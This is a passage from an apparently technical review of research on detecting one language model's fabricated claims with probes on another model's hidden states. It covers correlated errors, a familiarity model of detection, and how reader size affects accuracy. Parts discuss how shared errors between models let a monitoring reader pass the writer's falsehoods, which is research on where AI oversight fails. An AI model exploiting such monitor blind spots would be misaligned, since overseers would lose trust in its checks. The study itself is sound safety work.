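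Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they often chose the same wrong option, especially if both were accurate overall. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve. Errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the trend.

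Closed models also make similar errors, at least in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Forecasting isn't the same as recalling a fact, so this is only weak evidence that the models make similar errors about birth dates.

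A likely cause is that models learn from much the same public text. If only one web page gives Anna Reiter's birth date, most models will have learned it badly or not at all, while nearly every model knows a famous president's, which appears on thousands of pages. Ashuach and colleagues found some support for this. When they cut their factual questions down to the names and nouns, a probe kept a substantial part of its predictive power, so much of a question's difficulty seems to come from its subject.

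The most direct test of whether the writer's identity matters used a fine-tuned model instead of a probe. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a response is right, and used its probability of "yes" as the score. They trained it on graded responses from eight models and tested it on responses from two others. On Phi-3-mini, it reached an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a version trained on Phi-3-mini's own responses. On Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, it tied with the version trained on that model's responses, at about 0.88.

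In that experiment the prompt included the writer's name. Xiao and colleagues also trained a version without the name, which received only the letter of the chosen option so that it couldn't recognise the writer from its phrasing. Removing the name barely affected how well the version ranked right answers above wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.852 to 0.847. Accuracy fell more, from 79% to 76%.

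Overlap between models has a cost, however. A reader that tends to be unsure where the writer was unsure can flag the writer's guesses. A reader that has learned the same falsehood will pass it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of joint acceptance is

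$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept 1% of them. Across 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.28 between probes' errors, which would raise that joint rate to about 3.5%. Errors in the models' stated verdicts had a correlation of 0.25, so reading hidden states instead didn't make the errors more independent. The probes jointly accepted fewer false claims than the verdicts did, 9.1% against 13.3%, but only because they were more accurate.

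Choosing a reader from a different model family helps only a little. With one kind of probe, it lowered the correlation between the two models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly. Both models were judging ready-made claims in these experiments. The overlap could well be greater when one of the models writes the claims, because a model tends to repeat falsehoods it has learned.

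### Whether models represent correctness alike

Two models could get the same questions wrong while representing correctness differently. Probe weights failed to transfer between models in Deng and colleagues' pilot study, but that doesn't settle whether the models represent correctness differently, because a fair test must not depend on how each model arranges the numbers in its hidden states.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, do this with angles. They choose a few hundred texts as anchors, usually 300, and run each model over them. For a new text $x$, they join the model's hidden states from all layers into one long list $g(x)$ and compute its angle to the list for each anchor $a_k$:

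$$r_k(x) = \arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_k)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_k)\rVert}$$

Rotating all the lists together doesn't change the angles, and models of every size produce the same number of angles. A probe trained on one model's angles can therefore run on another's without refitting.

Across quiz questions, safety monitoring and mathematics, the transferred probes kept on average at least 85% of the margin by which same-model AUROC exceeded chance (0.5). On two-option questions from MMLU, AUROC fell only from 0.962 to 0.959. On TruthfulQA it fell from 0.891 to 0.725, keeping 58% of the margin. Llama 2's confidence also transferred badly to GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, so the signs that models share may be least useful for detecting popular falsehoods.

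This is good evidence that models organise information about their answers in similar ways, but weaker evidence about fabrication. In the quizzes, the probe used the hidden states just before the answer to predict which option was correct. The models presumably agreed on many of the answers, so the probe may often have detected only which letter the model was about to choose. That differs from detecting an invented date in text that another model has already written.

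A comparison of two unrelated models suggests that they share only part of what they represent. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) looked at how much individual attention heads, which draw information from earlier tokens, respond to whether a text agrees with its context. Rotating the probe weights of Vicuna-7B to match those of Mistral-7B made them a better guide to which of Mistral's heads mattered, but still a worse one than weights from a model in Mistral's own family.

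The signal that models share may also reflect whether a model believes an answer rather than whether the answer is true. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected right and wrong answers from four models and asked each model whether it believed its own answer. A model's belief usually matches the facts, so a probe trained on correctness could be detecting either. Lu therefore tested probes on right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Beyond the early layers, the probes usually gave the endorsed wrong answers the higher correctness scores.

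Lu tested models on their own answers and on the supplied options of multiple-choice questions, and the main analyses covered only conflicts where the model was confident. If the result also holds for longer text from another writer, a probe on the reader model measures whether that model judges the text true more than whether the text is true. A probe would then work across models mainly because the reader model's judgments are often correct.

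### What access to the writer's hidden states is worth

A separate reader never receives the writer's hidden states, so it can only use the text and what it learned in training. Its success in the grid by Obeso and colleagues therefore means that most of a same-model probe's performance is possible without access to the writer.

The usual gap in the grid, 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC, reflects both access to the writer's private uncertainty and other differences between the detectors, so it doesn't measure the value of that access alone.

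One of them is the reader's ability. Gemma 7B detected Llama 2 7B's errors better than Llama 2 did, by 0.01 to 0.04. Private access can't make detection worse, since a probe can give no weight to information that doesn't help. Gemma's other advantages must therefore have outweighed whatever information Llama 2's hidden states contained about its own uncertainty.

Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. When they showed Llama 3 70B's answers to both Llama and Qwen 2.5 72B, Qwen was better at predicting which were right. Qwen also answers more of these questions correctly, 83.5% against Llama's 78.3%. Xiao and colleagues then removed the answers, so that the models had to predict success from the question alone and Qwen couldn't use its better knowledge of the right answer. The difference nearly disappeared, with Llama predicting its own success with 77.6% accuracy and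 Qwen predicting Llama's with 78.2%.

The training text can shift the gap in the other direction. Only the same-model probes in the grid were trained on text from the writer they were checking, so some of the cross-model loss may come from unfamiliar writing. For the Mistral detector, the swap of training data puts this effect at no more than 0.02, which is small but about the size of the gap.

When the writer and the reader find the same facts hard, a comparison of the two can completely hide the value of access to the writer's hidden states. Suppose neither model has learned Anna Reiter's birth date. The reader's uncertainty then predicts the writer's error, and a probe on the reader may score as well as one on the writer. The tie might only mean that the two models have similar gaps in what they learned, and the writer's hidden states could still contain information that the reader's lack.

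Ashuach and colleagues designed an experiment to remove this effect. They ran models on questions alone and trained probes to predict whether a particular model would answer correctly. Some probes used that model's own hidden states and others used a different model's. On the full test sets, neither kind was reliably better. They then scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

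On these disagreements, a model's own hidden states did better for factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. It was absent in the early layers and grew from roughly a third of the way through the layers, which fits the idea that it comes from the model's attempt to retrieve a fact. Mathematics showed no advantage at any depth, presumably because a problem's difficulty can be judged from the problem itself.

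So private access does help with facts, though only a little in this experiment. But both kinds of probe did badly on questions where the models disagreed. In a version of the experiment that added the larger Qwen3-32B, the published differences imply that both kinds scored close to 0.5 on average on trivia questions, which is no better than guessing. The probes' success on the full test sets must have come mainly from questions where the models agreed.

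These results concern questions alone, but a reader of finished text also sees the answer. If the reader has learned that Reiter was born in 2004 and the writer prints 2002, the reader's hidden states can reflect the conflict. A probe that had only the question might predict a correct answer, because the reader could answer it easily. Seeing the answer helps less if the writer correctly prints 2004 and the reader never learned the date, because the answer alone doesn't show that it's right.

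### Knowledge or wording

A detector that works on every writer might still be relying on wording instead of checking facts. If fabricated passages tend to have recognisable wording, any reader can pick it up, because every reader receives the same words. For example, a long citation with exact page numbers may be more likely to be invented than the name of a capital city, and a probe could learn this without learning anything about the citation or the city.

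In some tests, the wording alone is almost enough to tell false answers from correct ones. HaluEval, a widely used collection, pairs correct answers with false ones that ChatGPT generated. *PARALLAX* describes a score that compares only the words of these answers, and it reached an AUROC of 0.98. A probe that scores that high on HaluEval may have learned only how ChatGPT writes false answers. On two collections of answers that models wrote freely, the word comparison was no better than guessing.

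Phrasing also helps in free answers. Xiao and colleagues found that a predictor was more accurate when it received a model's full response than when it received only the letter the model chose, perhaps partly because "I believe the answer is 4" gives a predictor more information than "4" does. The advantage persisted when one predictor covered eight writers, so at least some of these cues are common to several models. Wording could therefore be a useful shared sign of fabrication, but it would have little to do with whether the models represent facts alike.

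Some probes clearly detect more than wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes for true and false statements with classifiers that receive only word patterns. On most of the collections of statements, these classifiers scored close to guessing. Two of the probes were trained on statements comparing numbers, then tested on statements about Spanish words and their English translations. Both got 97% right, compared with 49% from word patterns alone.

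In the same comparison, however, a probe from the smaller of the two models, trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, got only 7% right, so it had evidently learned something that reverses between the two kinds of statement. The statements are also short and uniform by design, which removes most of the stylistic cues that a biography contains. The results show that a model's hidden states can carry information about truth beyond the wording, but not that a probe trained on biographies uses it.

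The training-data swap by Obeso and colleagues rules out only part of the stylistic explanation. It makes a strong dependence on Mistral's own habits unlikely, but all the text came from chat models answering similar prompts, and those models may share habits. The method of Han and colleagues, which rewrites the text as separate claims, removes more of the original phrasing but keeps the content of the claims, such as an invented prize.

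A better test keeps the wording fixed and changes only the fact. "She was born in Graz in 2004" is true of Reiter and "She was born in Graz in 2002" is false, but the two sentences have the same style. A reader that has learned the date could use it to score them differently, while one that hasn't could separate them only by luck, however many signs of fabrication it shares with the writer. We can't tell from high average scores across writers how often a detector has to judge facts its reader hasn't learned, because the averages also include facts it has.

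## The view that a reader can check only what it knows

If a reader never learned a fact, a probe on its hidden states may detect only that the claim is unfamiliar. The probe's score would then reflect gaps in the reader's training, and would match the writer's errors only if the two models had learned mostly the same facts.

Take Anna Reiter again, whose true birth year is 2004. There are four cases, depending on what the writer prints and whether the reader has learned the year:

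| | Reader has learned the year | Reader hasn't learned the year |
|---|---|---|
| Writer prints 2004 (true) | Looks familiar and passes | Looks unfamiliar and gets a false flag |
| Writer prints 2002 (false) | Conflicts with what the reader learned and gets a correct flag | Looks unfamiliar and gets a correct flag |

The correct flag in the right-hand column is partly luck, because the detector would have flagged 2004 as well. A test with few true but obscure facts can't reveal this flaw. A writer that has learned much more than the reader will state many such facts, and Obeso and colleagues give this as the reason their readers score lower on text from larger writers.

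A reader can also have learned something false. If it learned from a widely copied web page that Reiter was born in 2002, it will pass text that repeats the error and flag text that correctly gives 2004.

### A simple model of familiarity

A simple calculation, not fitted to any experiment's data, illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose every claim looks either familiar or unfamiliar to the reader, and the detector flags the unfamiliar ones. Let $f$ be the fraction of true claims that look familiar, and $m$ the fraction of false claims that do.

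Now pick one true claim and one false claim at random. The detector ranks them correctly if the true one looks familiar and the false one doesn't, which happens with probability $f(1-m)$. If both look familiar or both look unfamiliar, their scores tie, and AUROC counts a tie as half. Therefore

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = f(1-m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-f)(1-m) + fm\big] = \frac{1+f-m}{2}$$

If no false claim looks familiar ($m = 0$), the AUROC is 0.95 for $f = 0.9$, 0.80 for $f = 0.6$ and 0.65 for $f = 0.3$. If a fifth of the false claims look familiar ($m = 0.2$), the AUROC for $f = 0.6$ drops to 0.70.

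The value of $f$ depends on both models. Suppose a long biography calls for 100 details, and the writer gets every detail it has learned right and guesses the rest wrong. Suppose also that the writer has learned everything the reader has learned, and that $m$ is 0.

| Details the writer has learned | Details the reader has learned | $f$ | Correct flags | False flags | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
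| 55 | 50 | 0.91 | 45 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 85 | 50 | 0.59 | 15 | 35 | 0.79 |
| 85 | 70 | 0.82 | 15 | 15 | 0.91 |

In the first two rows, the same reader flags the same 50 details. With the weaker writer, 45 of those flags are correct. The better-informed writer makes far fewer errors, so most of the flags are false. A larger reader that has learned 20 more details raises 20 fewer false flags and recovers most of the lost AUROC.

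The effect of a larger reader on $m$ is harder to predict, because the reader has learned more true facts that would conflict with a false claim but may also have learned more common misconceptions.

### Internal features for known and unknown names

Models have internal signals of the kind this view requires. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the rest. They searched the hidden states with sparse autoencoders, which break each hidden state down into a few active features from a large set.

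Across all four kinds of entity, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, "Michael Jordan" and the film title "12 Angry Men" activate known-name features, while the altered versions "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activate unknown-name features. The clearest of these features were in the middle layers.

These features also affect what the model writes. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the chat version of the smaller model made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could even make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had otherwise refused to answer questions about. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

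One of their checks comes close to the false-flag case. They ran the models on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active more often on these titles, and the known-name features less often, although the songs are real. A probe that relied on such features would treat a correct mention of a new song much like an invented title. (Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data anyway.)

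Recognising names isn't enough to check a claim, though, because a sentence can link two famous names wrongly. Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for features that predict wrong answers, and the best one they found in a small Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary sentences about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. A probe on the reader model that used this feature might therefore give a higher hallucination score to an accurate biography that mentions something undisclosed.

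### Falsehoods that look familiar

These features exist, but hallucination probes may not rely on them. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

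A large change meant that the answer depended on something the model had learned about the subject. Cheang and colleagues call wrong answers of this kind associated hallucinations. "Chicago" would be one, because Obama's name often appears near Chicago in the training text. A small change meant that the model had guessed with little reference to the subject, and they call these wrong answers unassociated hallucinations. Llama 3 gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

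A probe on Llama 3's hidden states separated right answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, and from associated errors with an AUROC of 0.69. Mistral's results were similar, at 0.92 and 0.63.

The researchers also ranked the answers by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, which contain no information about the answer. This ranking scored 0.87 on Llama 3's unassociated errors, not far below the probe, and 0.48 on its associated errors. A probe could therefore get most of its success on unassociated errors from the subject's familiarity alone.

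Associated errors are more common on popular subjects. In the least popular of three groups, Llama 3 got 5% of the answers right, and 1% of its answers were associated errors. In the most popular group, it got 52% right, and 14% were associated errors. Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of its errors in the least popular group and nearly 30% in the most popular. They may also make up a larger share of a better-informed writer's errors, which would raise $m$ if the reader had learned the same associations.

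Cheang and colleagues tested each model on its own answers, so a separate reader might not share the association between Obama and Chicago. How often a reader would share such an association depends on how often different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that nearly every pair of models picked the same wrong option more often than chance when both missed a question. This was true of every pair on one leaderboard, where the chance rate was 12.7%, and of 97.5% of pairs on another.

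Gorbett and colleagues measured something closer to $m$. They paired probes on different models and counted how many of the more accurate probe's false acceptances the other probe rejected. On average it rejected 39% with one kind of probe and 43% with another, so both probes accepted about 60%. If the writer's false statements were like these, $m$ would be about 0.6, and even an $f$ of 0.9 would give an AUROC of only 0.65.

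That is probably too pessimistic for a biography. Gorbett and colleagues used ready-made claims from test sets, while many of the claims a writer model invents are guesses about things neither model has learned, which wouldn't look familiar to the reader model. The share of false claims that both probes accepted also varied widely around the average, from 0.5% to 29% across combinations of models and datasets.

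The familiarity model also loses information because it treats every accepted claim alike. Gorbett and colleagues found that, among claims both simpler probes accepted, the scores of a more accurate kind of probe separated false from true with an AUROC of 0.90. The hidden states therefore did contain information about many shared errors. But when the researchers trained detectors for shared errors on some datasets and tested them on a different one, the average AUROC fell to about 0.65.

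Adding readers may help less than one would expect from their number. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli in which nine frontier models that graded text provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

### Artificial errors and a model's own errors

A detector can also look better than it is because its test contains errors that no model would make. In an early experiment, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) compared a model's own errors with errors introduced by people or programs. Llama 2 13B summarised news articles, continued conversations using a supplied fact, and described restaurants from a list of attributes. Annotators marked whatever the source didn't support. For the artificial errors, the researchers used summaries with mistakes edited in. For the other two tasks, they altered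 the source so that a correct response no longer matched it.

They scored whole responses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of bad responses that get flagged.

| Training errors | Test errors | Summaries | Conversations | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | Model's own | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Artificial | Model's own | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
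| Model's own | Artificial | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Artificial | Artificial | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Artificial errors were the easiest to detect for a probe trained on them, but that training transferred poorly. Because F1 depends on how common errors are, the scores in the second row should be compared with those from flagging the model's responses at random, which were 0.43, 0.79 and 0.71 at the best rate for each task. On the restaurant descriptions, the probe trained on artificial errors did no better than random flagging.

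One plausible reason is that the model wouldn't have written an edited-in error, while its own errors are typical of what it writes. Errors from a separate writer model presumably fall somewhere in between, and closer to the reader's own if the two models learned from the same text. The very low 0.17 on summaries may partly reflect different labelling rules for the two sets.

In the same experiment, CH-Wang and colleagues also ran the 13B model's text through the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2, and found no statistically significant difference in detection. Every reader had the source, so it could compare the two texts without having learned the facts. The result therefore supports the opposing view less than it seems to.

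*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis et al., 2025) removed the source and applied a known truth detector to realistic statements instead of artificial ones. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) published the detector, a small neural network that reads the hidden state of a statement's last token. They made most of their false statements by inserting random values into templates, which produced sentences like "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". On the middle layer of Llama 2 7B, the detector classified 83% of such statements correctly, including those on topics absent from its training.

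Servedio and colleagues then replaced the random values with wrong ones that were plausible to the model, and accuracy fell to 74%. On the model's own answers to trivia questions, the detector was 59% accurate after they retrained it on answers of that kind. Guessing would get about half right. The detector trained only on the artificial statements also did badly on these answers.

They argue that a model can judge a statement "only if it has prior exposure to it", so they sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept only the questions the model answered correctly about half the time. They assumed the model had learned something about these facts but tended to hallucinate.

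Because of that choice, the 59% comes from questions on which the model was unsure, so it is weak evidence about the average question. But each question came with both right and wrong answers, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting that the subject was obscure or the question hard. Obeso and colleagues used an ordinary sample from the same trivia collection, and their linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.92. The models and metrics differ, but the gap is what one would expect if probes get much of their accuracy from the subject or the question.

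### Cues that don't require the fact

A good objection to this view is that a reader can find a claim suspicious without having learned the fact. If a biography has Reiter born in 2002 and entering parliament in 2012, general knowledge is enough to tell that something is wrong. A probe could also learn patterns in how models guess from labelled examples. For instance, a writer that does not know a birthplace may tend to guess the largest city in the region.

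Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on factual text and then applied them to solutions of mathematics problems, which contain no names or dates to recognise. The linear probes still scored about 0.85 at picking out the wrong solutions. This suggests that the probes use more than recognition, although each model was reading its own solutions, and some of the signal may have reflected only how hard a problem was.

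Some cues would become unreliable if the writer changed. A contradiction between two dates suggests an error whichever model wrote them, but a probe trained on text from small models might also learn that exact birth dates of minor politicians are usually invented. Applied to a writer that has learned those dates, this rule would produce false flags, just as the reader's unfamiliarity with a fact does.

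The familiarity model can include such cues. Suppose the detector also ranks the unfamiliar claims among themselves, and let $c$ be its AUROC on those claims alone. With $m = 0$,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = f + (1-f)\,c$$

A reader that knows the facts behind 60% of the claims ($f = 0.6$) and uses other cues to score 0.7 on the rest ($c = 0.7$) scores 0.88 overall. A reader with no such cues ($c = 0.5$) gets the same score if $f$ is 0.76. An overall score therefore can't show whether a reader can check claims beyond what it knows, but measuring $c$ could.

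### A test that would separate the two views

To measure $c$, researchers need facts that the writer has learned and the reader hasn't, and made-up claims that are equally obscure. They can find what the reader doesn't know by questioning it repeatedly, as Ferrando and colleagues did, or they can use facts newer than its training data. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) instead searches a model's training text to identify names the model hasn't encountered, which works only if that text is available to search.

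The choice of inventions could determine the result. If the researchers swap a true year for a random nearby one, a reader that hasn't learned the date can't tell the two apart, and $c$ will be about 0.5 even if real fabrications contain many cues. If they compare famous facts with obscure inventions, familiarity alone will produce a high score. The inventions should therefore be errors the writer actually made, matched to the true claims by kind of detail and by the popularity of the subject.

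Invented names of people and places also need to resemble real ones, because a probe could otherwise detect them by their strange spelling. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) uses invented names from an earlier dataset that preserve the letter patterns of real ones, such as the city of "Norminsk" in "Jamoates". It also includes statements about well-known fictional places, such as Bikini Bottom. If a probe accepted Bikini Bottom as a real city but flagged a real, obscure town, it would be detecting familiarity.

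The probe should be trained on ordinary text and only tested on the matched claims. Ashuach and colleagues likewise kept questions that exactly one of two models answered correctly out of training. One model is right on these questions whenever the other is wrong, so a probe trained on them to predict one model's correctness could have scored well by predicting the other's and reversing the result.

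The labels also need to come from records that settle whether each claim is true, not from a web search that may fail to confirm an obscure fact.

Finally, the researchers should run the same claims through a reader that has learned the facts. If it separates the true claims from the false ones well while the first reader stays near 0.5, the first reader's missing knowledge is the likely cause. If the first reader does nearly as well on these claims as it does on ordinary text, it must be using signs of fabrication that don't depend on knowing the facts.

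## Whether a larger reader closes the gap

If a reader fails mainly on facts it hasn't learned, a larger reader should do better, because larger models usually learn more facts in training. The advantage should be greatest on text from writers that have learned the most facts. Han and colleagues tested readers over the widest range of sizes, from 3 billion to 405 billion parameters. One set of results in their paper fits the prediction well, but others don't.

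### Llama readers of four sizes

The readers were Llama models with 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Han and colleagues trained each reader's probe on claims from that model's own answers to LongFact questions, which cover a wide range of subjects. The labels for these claims came from web search. For the test, each reader and the closed model GPT-4o-mini wrote biographies of 30 people. GPT-4o-mini's biographies yielded 1,386 claims. An automated procedure called FActScore labelled the test claims by looking for support in Wikipedia.

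| Reader | AUROC on its own text | AUROC on GPT-4o-mini's text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.726 | 0.625 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.736 | 0.653 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.745 | 0.691 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.758 | 0.708 | 0.05 |

From the smallest reader to the largest, AUROC rises by 0.083 on GPT-4o-mini's claims and by 0.032 on the readers' own text, so the gap between the columns halves. The published margin of error for each score is between 0.01 and 0.02. The 0.083 rise is well outside that range, but the 0.017 gain from 70B to 405B could be chance. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because all the claims concern 30 people and claims about the same person tend to be right or wrong together.

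In the simple familiarity model, where AUROC is $(1+f-m)/2$, the scores on GPT-4o-mini's text correspond to a rise in $f-m$ from 0.25 with the 3B reader to 0.42 with the 405B reader. If $m$ were the same for both, the larger reader would recognise about 17 more of every 100 true claims. That seems plausible for a model 135 times as large, but the experiment didn't measure what either reader had learned.

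Han and colleagues describe the improvement with size as log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in size adds about the same amount to the score. This roughly fits the scores on the readers' own text, which rise by about 0.015 per tenfold increase. On GPT-4o-mini's text, the gain per tenfold increase shrinks from 0.066 between 3B and 8B to 0.040 between 8B and 70B and 0.022 between 70B and 405B. The computation per claim grows roughly in line with the number of parameters, so the 405B reader needs nearly six times as much as the 70B reader to score 0.017 higher.

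The shrinking difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two columns come from different test sets. The own-text test set also changes from row to row, since each model wrote its own biographies. About 34% of the 3B model's claims were true, compared with 54% for the 8B model and 71% for the 70B model. The 3B model's true claims are probably mostly well-known facts, while the 70B model's probably include more obscure ones. Measuring the gap properly would require comparing each reader with a probe on GPT-4o-mini's own hidden states, using the same claims, which only OpenAI could do.

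All four readers scored the same GPT-4o-mini claims, so the rise in that column is the better evidence that size helps. But Llama 405B may well have learned more facts than GPT-4o-mini, which is one of OpenAI's small models. If so, the reader's missing knowledge can't explain much of the remaining 0.05 gap. The probe may have been less accurate on unfamiliar writing, or GPT-4o-mini may have made false claims that looked familiar to the reader.

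### Small Llama readers on text from larger ones

Han and colleagues also ran the smaller Llama readers on biographies written by the larger Llama models. Each column below covers one writer, so all its scores are for the same text.

| Reader | 3B's text | 8B's text | 70B's text | 405B's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.726 | 0.722 | 0.710 | 0.700 |
| 8B | | 0.741 | 0.720 | 0.767 |
| 70B | | | 0.745 | 0.773 |
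| 405B | | | | 0.758 |

(For the 8B reader on its own text, the paper gives 0.741 here and 0.736 in the earlier comparison, so differences of about 0.005 mean little.)

Larger readers do better in almost every comparison within a column. The exception is the 405B model's text, on which the 70B reader beats the 405B model itself. The gains are uneven. On that text, moving from the 3B reader to the 8B adds 0.067, but moving from the 8B to the 70B adds only 0.006.

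The 3B reader's scores fit the prediction that a reader does worse on text from better-informed writers, falling steadily from 0.726 on its own text to 0.700 on the 405B model's. But the 8B reader scores higher on the 405B model's text (0.767) than on its own (0.741), and so does the 70B reader.

The 8B reader scored 0.026 higher on the 405B model's text than on its own, but it should have scored lower if missing knowledge were the main limit on detection. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.01, so the advantage may be partly chance, but the reader clearly didn't score lower. Perhaps the 405B model's false claims were easier to recognise for other reasons, such as their wording, although that doesn't explain why the 3B reader didn't benefit too.

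### Older closed writers

A third set of results gives stronger evidence against a size effect. Han and colleagues tested four readers on claims that people had already labelled, taken from published biographies written by three closed systems. These systems included InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it writes.

| Reader | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
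|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.692 | 0.689 | 0.623 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.732 | 0.698 | 0.628 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.612 | 0.604 | 0.551 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.701 | 0.650 | 0.605 |

The 8B reader does best on all three writers. On ChatGPT's claims, the 70B reader scores 0.039 below the 3B reader, and each score has a margin of error of about 0.01. Han and colleagues say the 3B reader "rivals" the 70B one. The 3B reader is better on two of the three writers, clearly on one and slightly on the other.

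A lack of facts can't explain the 70B reader's low score, because the 70B model's own biographies were about twice as accurate as the 3B model's. Knowledge also can't easily explain why Gemma 2 9B scores 0.094 lower than the 8B Llama as a reader of ChatGPT's claims, since the two models' own biographies were about equally accurate, at 56% for Gemma and 54% for Llama. Evidently, a model can have learned a fact without its probe making good use of it.

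One possible cause is the form of the claims. In the other experiments, GPT-4o-mini split both the training and test text into claims that all end with a punctuation mark. Han and colleagues credit part of their probes' success to this uniformity. Other people had prepared the claims for the older biographies. The probes use the hidden state of the last token, so even a small change in how claims end could affect some readers more than others.

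Every reader does worst on PerplexityAI's claims. Between InstructGPT's text and PerplexityAI's, the 3B reader loses 0.069 and the 70B reader loses 0.096. This is evidence against missing knowledge as the cause. PerplexityAI searches the web, so it can correctly state facts that no reader has learned, but if that explained the loss, the larger reader should lose less than the smaller one.

Errors in the labels for these biographies, which depend on Wikipedia, could also explain the low scores. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025), a published version of the study of ChatGPT's biographies, warns that Wikipedia doesn't cover everything, so some true claims are labelled unsupported. Suppose PerplexityAI correctly took a politician's first job from a local newspaper, and Wikipedia doesn't mention it. The claim would count as false, and a reader that had learned the fact would lose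 credit for giving it a low hallucination score. Such errors would be most common for a writer with web access, and they'd penalise well-informed readers most.

### Unequal training data and probe sizes

The Llama comparisons have another weakness, which is that the larger readers generally had more training claims.

| Reader | Training claims | Topics | Numbers in a hidden state | Claims per number |
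|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,531 | 25 | 3,072 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,374 | 50 | 4,096 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,508 | 25 | 3,584 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4,204 | 75 | 8,192 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4,469 | 40 | 16,384 | 0.27 |

The 405B reader's probe had almost three times as many labelled claims as the 3B reader's. Some of its advantage on GPT-4o-mini's text may therefore come from better training. The readers with nearly equal amounts of data don't settle the matter. The 70B and 405B readers differ by only 6% in training claims, and by 0.017 in AUROC on GPT-4o-mini's text, which is about the size of the margins of error. The 3B Llama and the 9B Gemma had almost the same number of claims on the same number of topics, and the smaller model did better on all three older writers. (They come from different families, so this isn't a clean test of size either.)

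Training every reader's probe on the same number of claims might put the larger readers at a disadvantage. Han and colleagues note that probes on larger models need more claims to work well. A probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state, so a probe on the 405B model has more than five times as many weights as one on the 3B model and can more easily overfit a small training set.

The number of training claims per weight, shown in the last column of the table, may explain some of the differences between readers. The 8B reader had by far the most and did best on the older closed writers. Gemma had the fewest of the four readers in that test and did worst. But the 405B reader had even fewer and did best on GPT-4o-mini's text, so the amount of training data can't explain all the differences.

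### Trivia answers with equal training data

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* compares readers using the same number of training questions for each. The method inserts a few extra embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent input tokens), usually before the text, and trains them together with a linear probe while the reader's own parameters stay fixed. The extra embeddings work somewhat like an instruction to the reader, except that training sets their numbers directly and they needn't correspond to any words.

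The cross-model tests used short factual questions from TriviaQA, with 10,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 17,944 for testing. The models gave brief answers, which counted as correct if they contained an accepted answer. Each detector was trained on its own model's answers and then scored other models' answers as well. One set of tests paired Qwen3 models of 0.6B, 8B and 32B with one another. Another paired the 8B and 32B models with Google's Gemma 3 12B, with no extra tuning for Gemma.

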